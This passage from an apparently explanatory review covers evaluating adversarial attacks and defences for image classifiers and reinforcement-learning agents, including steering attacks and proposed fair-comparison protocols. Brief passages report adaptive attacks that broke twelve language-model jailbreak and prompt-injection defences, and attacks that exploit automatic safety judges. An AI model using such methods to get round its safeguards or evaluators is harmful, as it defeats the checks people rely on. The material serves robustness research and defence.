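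Yamabe and colleagues' gradient attack, which works step by step, had full access to the undefended arm but closed the window in only 8% of episodes. A learned attacker with less access closed it in all of them. In many states, the agent's action was still far from the target policy's when the gradient search finished. Over all ten tasks, the step-by-step attack earned about 1,500 on average, compared with 972 for random noise and 3,234 for the best attack on each task. With these averages, the formula gives a normalised gain of 15% for the step-by-step attack and 63% for the best attacks. An evaluator who ran only the step-by-step attack would have missed about three-quarters of the gain that the best attacks achieved.

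An evaluation can also understate the danger if its attacker pursues the wrong objective. In the tests with walking robots, the attack that imitated a fast runner earned less reward than the attack that maximised speed directly. Against the TDRT Hopper, the imitating attack earned 1,481 and the direct attack earned 2,190. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the imitating attacker kept interfering when the robot was already moving in the right direction, which upset its balance. An evaluator who reports attack reward should include an attack that maximises that reward.

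### Averages that hide the worst target

The average normalised gain against TDRT over the ten robot-arm tasks is 22%. It is 15% or less on eight of them, but 88% on pressing the handle and almost 100% on closing the drawer. For SA-PPO, the average is 5% and the worst case is 29%.

The worst case is the right summary if the attacker can choose among several targets. If the attacker has no choice of target, the average is more informative, but only if the tested targets resemble the ones real attackers would want. The choice between the worst case and the average also matters for poisoning, where some images are much easier to redirect than others.

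Averages can also hide differences between episodes. Yamabe and colleagues found that at small budgets, attacks on the window and drawer tasks worked perfectly in some episodes and failed completely in others, apparently depending on where the arm started. An average attack reward halfway up the scale may therefore mean that the attack succeeds fully in half the episodes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends taking the most successful attack for each input before averaging over inputs. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can use both.

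### Which goal should the test attack have?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises evaluators to use both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which they used. Causing any error is easier in principle than causing a chosen one, but the two kinds of search usually have different aims. Most untargeted searches lower the model's confidence in the right label, while most targeted ones raise its confidence in another, which isn't exactly the opposite.

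Suppose a classifier with ten labels is given an image of a cat. An untargeted search lowers the probability of "cat" to 40% but spreads the rest evenly, so each wrong label gets less than 7% and the classifier still outputs "cat". A search aimed at "dog" raises the probability of "dog" to 45% and leaves "cat" at 44%. This second search makes the classifier wrong, even though it leaves "cat" with a higher probability than the untargeted search did.

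Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the defender has promised. According to the guide, defenders should state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and attackers should stay within it. If a malware detector's designer promises only that attackers can't disguise malicious programs as harmless ones, an attacker who gets a harmless program flagged hasn't broken that promise. If the designer promises correct labels, the evaluator should run both kinds of search and count every error.

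### Attacks that ignore the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows how well it resists attackers who don't know about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls such tests "of very limited utility", because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences, and the attacks may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. An evaluator should instead work out why the defence stops existing attacks, then design an attack that gets around it. For example, if a detector guards a classifier, the attack has to fool both at once.

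The attacker in such a test should know how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The trapdoors' signatures, described earlier, would have to meet both conditions.

Language-model defences have done badly by this standard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each defence. None proved robust. Against most, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported near-zero attack success rates.

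### Success rates that aren't comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its own quantity. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, which would be unfair however large the sample.

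Comparing the success rate of targeted attacks on one defence with that of untargeted attacks on another is the same kind of mistake. The number of tries also matters. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who gets 50 tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even when the goal and the number of tries match, the measured success rate depends on how each attempt is judged. In *AgentDojo*, a program checks the agent's accounts and messages, but most jailbreak tests use a language model as the judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently because it swaps two percentages.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automatic judges were on average only slightly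 more accurate than a coin flip.

Repeated tries greatly increase the effect of such errors. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, and an attacker tries 10,000 times for each request, the maximum in that study. Even if the model never gives a harmful answer, the attacker will almost certainly record a success on every request. Some attacks also use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, so they may end up fooling the judge instead of the model.

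A partial remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A reported rate of 60% with a precision of 40% becomes 24%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how common such misses are, because people read only the flagged answers. The paper also recommends requiring several flagged answers per request before counting a success, and offers a set of requests that judges find easier to assess. These requests give more reliable scores but leave out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

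### Auditing a defence with planted examples

Standard tests use whatever images happen to be in the test set. Jung and Szyller instead create difficult cases on purpose by planting mislabelled examples, which they call canaries, in the training data. The audit works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reference model. For each training image $x$ with the right label $y$, find the wrong label $\tilde y$ with the highest score, and the margin $m(x)=z_y(x)-z_{\tilde y}(x)$ between the two scores.
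2. Estimate how small an attacker could make that margin within the budget, using $m(x)-\epsilon\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$.
3. Take the images with the lowest estimates, up to 1% or 5% of the training set, and change their labels to $\tilde y$.
4. Train the defended model on the altered data.
5. Keep the planted images that the model has learned to label $\tilde y$, and run a targeted attack on each to restore the right label.

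A high recovery rate means that small changes easily reverse what the model learned about these images. Jung and Szyller tested three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. These are the results with 1% of the images planted:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Planted images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
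| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

The methods score almost the same on the usual measures but differ widely in the audit. With standard adversarial training, the attack recovered 61.13% of the learned planted images at half the budget.

The gap between the last two columns may arise partly because planted images are easier to steer than ordinary ones, so it doesn't mean that an attacker could steer 91% of ordinary images. A planted image still looks like its true class, so the model has to learn it as an exception, and a small change may undo that. Jung and Szyller's comparison supports this explanation. When they planted randomly chosen images in the TRADES model, each with its most plausible wrong label, the attack recovered 53.91% of them, compared with an ordinary success rate of 39.20%. More than half of the gap for TRADES therefore appears even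 without a search for weak spots.

The audit also requires retraining the model, so it tests a training method rather than the exact model an operator has deployed. It covers only the planted images that the model learns. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models learned between 2% and 15% of these images, so those results may describe an unusual minority.

### What a certificate can replace

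A valid certificate makes it unnecessary to search for stronger attacks on the inputs, budget and harm that it covers. In Jung and Szyller's audit, no attack succeeded inside a certified radius, which is the largest change that provably leaves the label the same. But the radii were much smaller for planted images than for ordinary ones. With randomised smoothing, the average was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones. With CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090. About 4.6% of CROWN-IBP's planted images had a radius of zero, meaning no certified protection, which an average radius would not show.

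Certificates also complement attacks by giving a lower bound on robust accuracy, where attacks give an upper bound. If attacks leave 50% of test images correctly labelled and a proof covers 30%, the true robust accuracy on those images is between 30% and 50%. A wide gap may mean the attacks are weak, the proof is too cautious, or both. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the best defences without proofs often appeared far more robust than those with them, at least in 2019.

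The proof usually covers only the inputs somebody checked, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next image a deployed system receives. It also doesn't show that the budget is realistic, and an attack that replaces the whole scene, like SHIFT, falls outside that budget. Software can break the guarantee too. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which attackers exploited rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

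For steering, a certificate's main limit is that it covers only the harm it specifies. A guarantee on the agent's reward doesn't restrict what the agent does to earn it, as the example of roads A and B showed. An evaluator with only that kind of proof still needs to run steering attacks and measure the attack reward.

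## How should a fair comparison of the two kinds of defence be designed?

A fair comparison would train every defence on the same task, attack each one with equal effort to steer it and to degrade it, and compare the defences at equal levels of performance without an attack. Published experiments on agents don't meet all these conditions. In Yamabe and colleagues' study, for example, the agents trained against a reward-minimising attacker never faced one in the tests.

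*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers, offers a partial model. It tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks changed pixel values, while others shifted colours or bent the image. A defence's score against an attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a classifier trained against that attack alone. The best average score was 67.76, but no defence scored above 3.30 against the attack it handled worst. The three defences with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's largest gap.

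All of these attackers wanted a wrong label and differed only in how they altered the image. To compare defences against steering attacks with defences against degrading attacks, researchers also have to vary the attacker's goal.

### Test every defence under four conditions

A fair comparison should test each defended agent with no attack, with random noise, with a reward-minimisation attack and with a set of steering attacks. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) already reports scores without an attack as a measure of capability, scores under random changes as a measure of tolerance of interference, and scores under attack as a measure of resistance.

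The test without an attack matters because a defence can do more harm than the attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. On a simulated driving task, one undefended agent kept its full reward under a gradient attack, but kept only 15% with a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. The scores are averages over several attack budgets, including zero, so they don't separate the detector's own damage from the attack's.

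A fair comparison also needs a competent undefended agent. Mohan and colleagues attacked one agent that had barely learned to land a simulated spacecraft, and its score rose by between 28% and 47%. They attribute the rise to small disturbances that happened to help a poor policy, and warn against reading it as robustness.

As a related control, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ran their image attacks on only the images that every system got right before the attack. An equivalent test for agents would use only starting positions from which every defended agent succeeds without an attack. Clean performance must still be measured from all starting positions, because otherwise a defence that ruined the agent's performance from half of them would look harmless.

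### Hold everything else equal

Every defence should start with the same network, training data and amount of computation. If these differ, the comparison partly measures their effects. In further experiments by Dai and colleagues, adding a million synthetic images to the training data raised a classifier's average score but hardly changed its worst-case score. Longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case, and smaller networks often did better than larger ones.

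*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) comes close to this standard. It compares eight ways of training robust agents, using the same network and two million training steps for each. Equal steps don't mean equal computation, however, because a defence that trains its own attacker takes longer per step. Researchers should therefore give every defence the same number of hours on the same hardware, use any time left over to tune the faster ones further, and publish the total time each one used. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report running time or memory use.

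Every defence should be tested at the same attack budgets, and at more than one, because the ranking can change with the budget. Suppose classifier A keeps 60% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while classifier B keeps 50% and 35%. A is more accurate at the smaller budget and B at the larger. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found many such reversals. When they varied the budget for attacks whose size is measured by Euclidean length, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking.

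Agents can also specialise in the attack strength used in training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained at a single strength did well at that strength, but a more general agent beat them when there was no attack or the attack was stronger. A reasonable test would include attacks at half the training strength, the same strength and double the strength.

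### Tune every defence equally hard

Yamabe and colleagues tried up to 32 combinations of settings for most defences but up to 96 for RAD and WocaR, which had an extra learning rate to set. They kept the agent with the highest clean reward, which favours settings under which a defence does little.

Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the agent that did best. Its score is therefore the best of several on the same test, and some of it may be luck. It would be fairer to give each defence the same number of trials, choose its settings using one set of attackers, and test the chosen agent once against a different set.

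The strength of a smoothing penalty, $\lambda$, needs particular care because a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more robust but lowers its performance when there is no attack. Andam and colleagues' own method adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The designer sets the largest share of its reward that the agent may lose to an attack, and $\lambda$ rises whenever the estimated loss exceeds that share. The estimate is too rough for this permitted loss to serve as a common scale for comparing defences. With a permitted loss of 20%, one of their Hopper agents earned 2,617 without an attack and 1,487 under the worst one, a loss of 43%. Researchers therefore have to match defences by measured results rather than by their settings.

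One way is to train each defence at several strengths and draw its trade-off curve. If defence $D$ at strength $\lambda$ has clean reward $C_D(\lambda)$ and the strongest attack on it earns an attack reward of $A_D(\lambda)$, then

$$C^*_D(a)=\max_{\lambda}\{\,C_D(\lambda) : A_D(\lambda)\le a\,\}$$

is the best clean reward available while holding the attacker to $a$. Defence $D$ is clearly better than another if its curve is higher at every $a$ that an operator might accept. Researchers can also match the defences on clean reward and compare the attack rewards.

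### TDRT and SA-PPO at equal robustness

Yamabe and colleagues' comparison of TDRT with SA-PPO shows how much matching can matter. TDRT's average gain in clean reward was 28.2%, but the median over the ten robot-arm tasks was about 13%, because two very large gains raised the average.

The largest gain, 96.5%, comes from the test in which the attacker wanted the arm to close a drawer. That comparison is flawed because TDRT failed to resist the attack and SA-PPO stopped it. The 33.9% gain in the handle-pressing test has the same flaw. Without these two tests, the average gain is 18.9% and the median is 9.6%.

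Both defences used $\lambda=0.3$ in those tests. For four of the tasks, Yamabe and colleagues also trained both with $\lambda$ at 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which makes a matched comparison possible. The next table applies the formula above with two illustrative limits on the attack reward, one strict and one looser. The $\lambda$ that gave each result is in brackets.

| Attacker's task | Limit on attack reward | TDRT, clean reward | SA-PPO, clean reward | TDRT's advantage |
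|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 500 | 4,412 (0.3) | 4,367 (0.3) | 1.0% |
| Close window | 1,000 | 4,512 (0.1) | 4,367 (0.3) | 3.3% |
| Open window | 300 | 4,403 (0.2) | 4,219 (0.1) | 4.4% |
| Open window | 500 | 4,512 (0.03) | 4,483 (0.03) | 0.6% |
| Open drawer | 450 | 4,843 (0.2) | 4,161 (0.3) | 16.4% |
| Open drawer | 700 | 4,843 (0.2) | 4,766 (0.2) | 1.6% |
| Close drawer | 500 | None | 2,183 (0.2) | No match |

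TDRT keeps an advantage on three of the four tasks, but the advantage is mostly small. On the drawer-opening task, it depends on the limit. SA-PPO needs a stronger penalty to meet the stricter limit, and that penalty lowers its clean reward by about 600 points. An operator might not need the stricter limit, because SA-PPO's weaker penalty already holds the attacker to 670, less than the 841 that random noise achieved against an undefended arm.

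TDRT did not resist the attack at any strength in the drawer-closing case, where its attack reward was always at least 4,592. SA-PPO also failed at the two weakest strengths. It resisted the attack from 0.2 upwards but lost about half its clean reward. An operator who had to prevent this attack would have to choose SA-PPO, and one who cared more about clean performance could do about as well with no defence.

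The sweep also helps address the earlier concern that TDRT may keep more clean performance only because it smooths less. If $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode lasts 500 steps, TDRT's penalty at $\lambda=0.5$ has about the same total weight as SA-PPO's at $\lambda=0.1$. The table lists the clean reward, then the attack reward, at those strengths.

| Attacker's task | TDRT, $\lambda=0.5$ | SA-PPO, $\lambda=0.1$ |
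|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,351 / 495 | 4,324 / 987 |
| Open window | 4,313 / 263 | 4,219 / 253 |
| Close drawer | 4,184 / 4,592 | 4,129 / 4,809 |
| Open drawer | 4,839 / 413 | 4,801 / 823 |

With similar total smoothing, TDRT had slightly higher clean reward on all four tasks and about half the attack reward on two of them. Putting more of the penalty on early steps seems to help.

Chance variation in training could still explain part of these differences. On the window-closing task, SA-PPO's clean reward rose from 4,218 to 4,367 when the penalty increased from 0.2 to 0.3, although a stronger penalty should lower it. That change is over three times the gap between the two defences at the strict limit. The results support a modest advantage for TDRT on three tasks rather than a general gain of 28%. Door unlocking would be the most useful task to sweep next, since both defences resisted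 the attack there and TDRT's clean reward was 82.5% higher.

### Draw the targets by a stated rule

Researchers who choose targets by hand may pick ones that suit their defence. They could instead choose by the following rule:

1. Define a family of goals, such as every position to which a robot arm could move an object.
2. Draw a fixed number of them at random before training any defence.
3. Train a target policy for each goal, and measure how much it earns on the agent's own task.
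4. Sort the targets by how much they would cost the agent.
5. Set some targets aside for tuning and keep the rest for the final test.

For step 4, let $J_0$ be the undefended agent's clean reward, assumed to be positive. The cost of a target is

$$h=\frac{J_0-J_R(\pi_{\text{tgt}})}{J_0}.$$

In the example of the vehicle that earns 10 on roads A and B and nothing on road C, the cost is 0 for road B and 1 for road C. Targets with a cost near 0 are neutral, and those with a negative cost are beneficial because they raise the agent's reward. An agent that already does its task as well as possible has no beneficial targets, so to test them researchers would have to stop its training early, as Yamabe and colleagues did with their walking robots.

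The test needs all three groups because defences that protect reward should behave differently on each. Protecting reward requires resisting harmful targets but not neutral ones, and it might even make beneficial targets easier to reach. The robot-arm tests used only opposite tasks, so they can't show whether this happens.

Researchers should keep in the comparison any targets that attacks cannot reach even when the agent is undefended, in case a defence makes them easier to reach, but report them separately.

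### Keep the test targets out of training

A defence can improve against the attack it trains on while getting worse against others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks and then tested them on six other kinds, including artificial fog, snow and warping. They scored each classifier out of about 100 by comparing its accuracy, over six attack strengths, with that of classifiers trained for the attack being tested.

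| Training budget (brightness levels out of 255) | Score on the training attack | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, training helped against both the attack used in training and unseen attacks. Between 4 and 16, the score on the training attack rose by 17 points, while the score on unseen attacks fell by almost 5. A researcher who tested only the training attack would therefore have chosen the wrong classifier for defending against an unpredictable attacker.

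Similarly, an agent trained to resist being steered to ten chosen destinations might resist those ten but still be easy to steer to an eleventh. Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on their six attacks, and the same rule should apply to the steering targets used for testing. The training and test targets should also be different kinds of goal, because a destination one metre from a training target is hardly new.

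Designers may still know something about the attacker. Dai and colleagues specify this with a "knowledge set", the list of attacks a designer may use when building a defence, which can contain all, some or none of the test attacks. For steering, a study could run one test in which designers know the family of goals but not the specific goals drawn, and another in which they know neither. TDRT's training would be the same in both, whereas a defence like RAT-ATLA, which trains against a chosen goal, could use the extra information.

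Once researchers publish the test targets, later designers can train on them, so each new round needs newly drawn targets. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies a similar problem for deployed classifiers, where the owner learns of a new attack and has to update the model quickly without losing robustness to old ones. A comparison could include such an update and measure how long it takes and how it changes the earlier scores.

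### Attack every defence equally hard

Each defence should be tested with the same effort by an attacker who knows how it works, because a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. One part of that effort is computation. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the model as a query and give each set of attacks a fixed total. How the attacker uses those queries also matters. When changes to the input were measured by Euclidean length, their combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

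Learned attacks on agents also need tuning. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each defence on each task, each with different settings, and reported the worst result. This took about 1,382 processor-hours per defence and task. All of these attackers were trained to lower the agent's reward, so a comparison of the two kinds of defence would need a similar search over attackers trained for the steering targets.

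Even when every defence is attacked with the same amount of computation, the comparison can be unfair if the attack is better suited to one defence than another, as the imitation attack was in the robot-arm tests. A skilled team should therefore spend the same amount of time looking for each defence's particular weakness, in addition to running the standard attacks. It would help to use the same stopping rule for each defence, such as ending the search when doubling the computation raises the attacker's success by less than one percentage point.

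The computing time is manageable with some planning. On one H100 graphics processor, Yamabe and colleagues needed 3.6 hours to train a PA-AD attacker and 4.3 hours for ATLA's learned attacker. Two defences at five strengths, with five training runs each, make 50 agents. Running both attacks for six steering targets and one reward-minimising goal would take about 55 hours per agent, or 2,800 hours in all, before any tuning. To reduce this, researchers could first measure clean reward, which takes little computing time, and run the full attacks only at strengths where the two defences have similar clean rewards.

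### Repeat the training as well as the test

Repeating the test episodes doesn't show how much retraining the agent would change the results. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) gives results for three random seeds for a defence that combines adversarial training with smoothing. Average success under attack was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but success in the worst test setting was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, a range of almost 12 percentage points. A study with one seed could easily rank two defences in the wrong order on their worst targets.

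Researchers should also find the attacker's success rate on the worst target for each trained agent before averaging over agents. Suppose a defence produces two agents. An attacker can steer the first to target A in 90% of attempts and to target B in 10%, and the second to A in 10% and to B in 90%. Averaging over the agents first gives 50% for each target, so the worst-case rate appears to be 50%, even though the attacker can steer each agent to one of the targets in 90% of attempts.

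The maximum result across targets also tends to exceed the true value when each result contains some chance, and it grows with the number of targets. Researchers should therefore test every defence on the same number of targets and retest the target with the worst result on new episodes.

Jung and Szyller separate two aspects of failure that a comparison could report alongside the average. Severity is higher when a smaller perturbation causes the failure, and coverage is how widely failures occur across the test cases. For steering, a comparison would measure severity by the smallest budget at which the attacker reaches any target, and coverage by the share of targets the attacker reaches at the standard budget.

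### Can one score rank defences against different harms?

The two kinds of harm have no common unit. If one attack makes a car arrive late and another diverts it to the attacker's shop, no experiment can show how many late arrivals equal one diverted trip. Any single score that combines the two harms therefore hides a judgement about how much each one matters.

The judgement can at least be explicit. Let $\ell$ be the share of its clean reward that an agent loses to the strongest reward-minimisation attack, and $g$ the attacker's normalised gain on the steering targets, as defined in the previous section. With a weight $w$ on steering, the total harm is

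$$S_w=(1-w)\,\ell+w\,g.$$

Suppose defence A has $\ell=0.10$ and $g=0.40$, while defence B has $\ell=0.25$ and $g=0.15$. Their scores are equal when the weight on steering is $w=0.375$. A is better for operators who give steering less weight than this, and B is better for those who give it more. Publishing this crossover point is more useful than naming a winner, because operators can apply their own weights. If one defence is better on both measures, it is better at every weight.

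Dai and colleagues' framework also lets the designer weight each attack by how often it will occur, if that is known. Otherwise the designer can use the worst result, or set a separate limit for each attack and reject any defence that exceeds one. Separate limits suit cases where no amount of ordinary performance would make up for a particular harm, such as an attacker directing a car at a pedestrian.

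Normalising the results also introduces weights. Dai and colleagues divide a defence's accuracy by a specialist's, so a defence with 40% accuracy where a specialist gets 80% scores 50, the same as one with 5% where a specialist gets 10%. Scionis and colleagues rank each defence by its distance from the best result that any tested defence achieves at each budget, so adding a new defence can change the scores of all the others. Harmful steering targets can count twice, because the same attack lowers the agent's reward and achieves the attacker's goal. The unweighted results should therefore appear next to any total.

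Researchers would fill in one copy of the table below for each attack budget and each level of clean performance at which they match the defences. They would report every result as an average over training runs, with its range.

| Measurement | No defence | Defence against degrading | Defence against steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength or other main setting | | | |
| Number of training runs | | | |
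| Hours of training and tuning | | | |
| Hours spent attacking | | | |
| Own reward, no attack | | | |
| Own reward, random noise | | | |
| Own reward, strongest reward-minimisation attack | | | |
| Attacker's gain, harmful targets (average / worst) | | | |
| Attacker's gain, neutral targets (average / worst) | | | |
| Attacker's gain, beneficial targets (average / worst) | | | |
| Attacker's gain, targets out of reach with no defence (average / worst) | | | |
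| Share of targets reached | | | |
| Smallest budget that reaches any target | | | |
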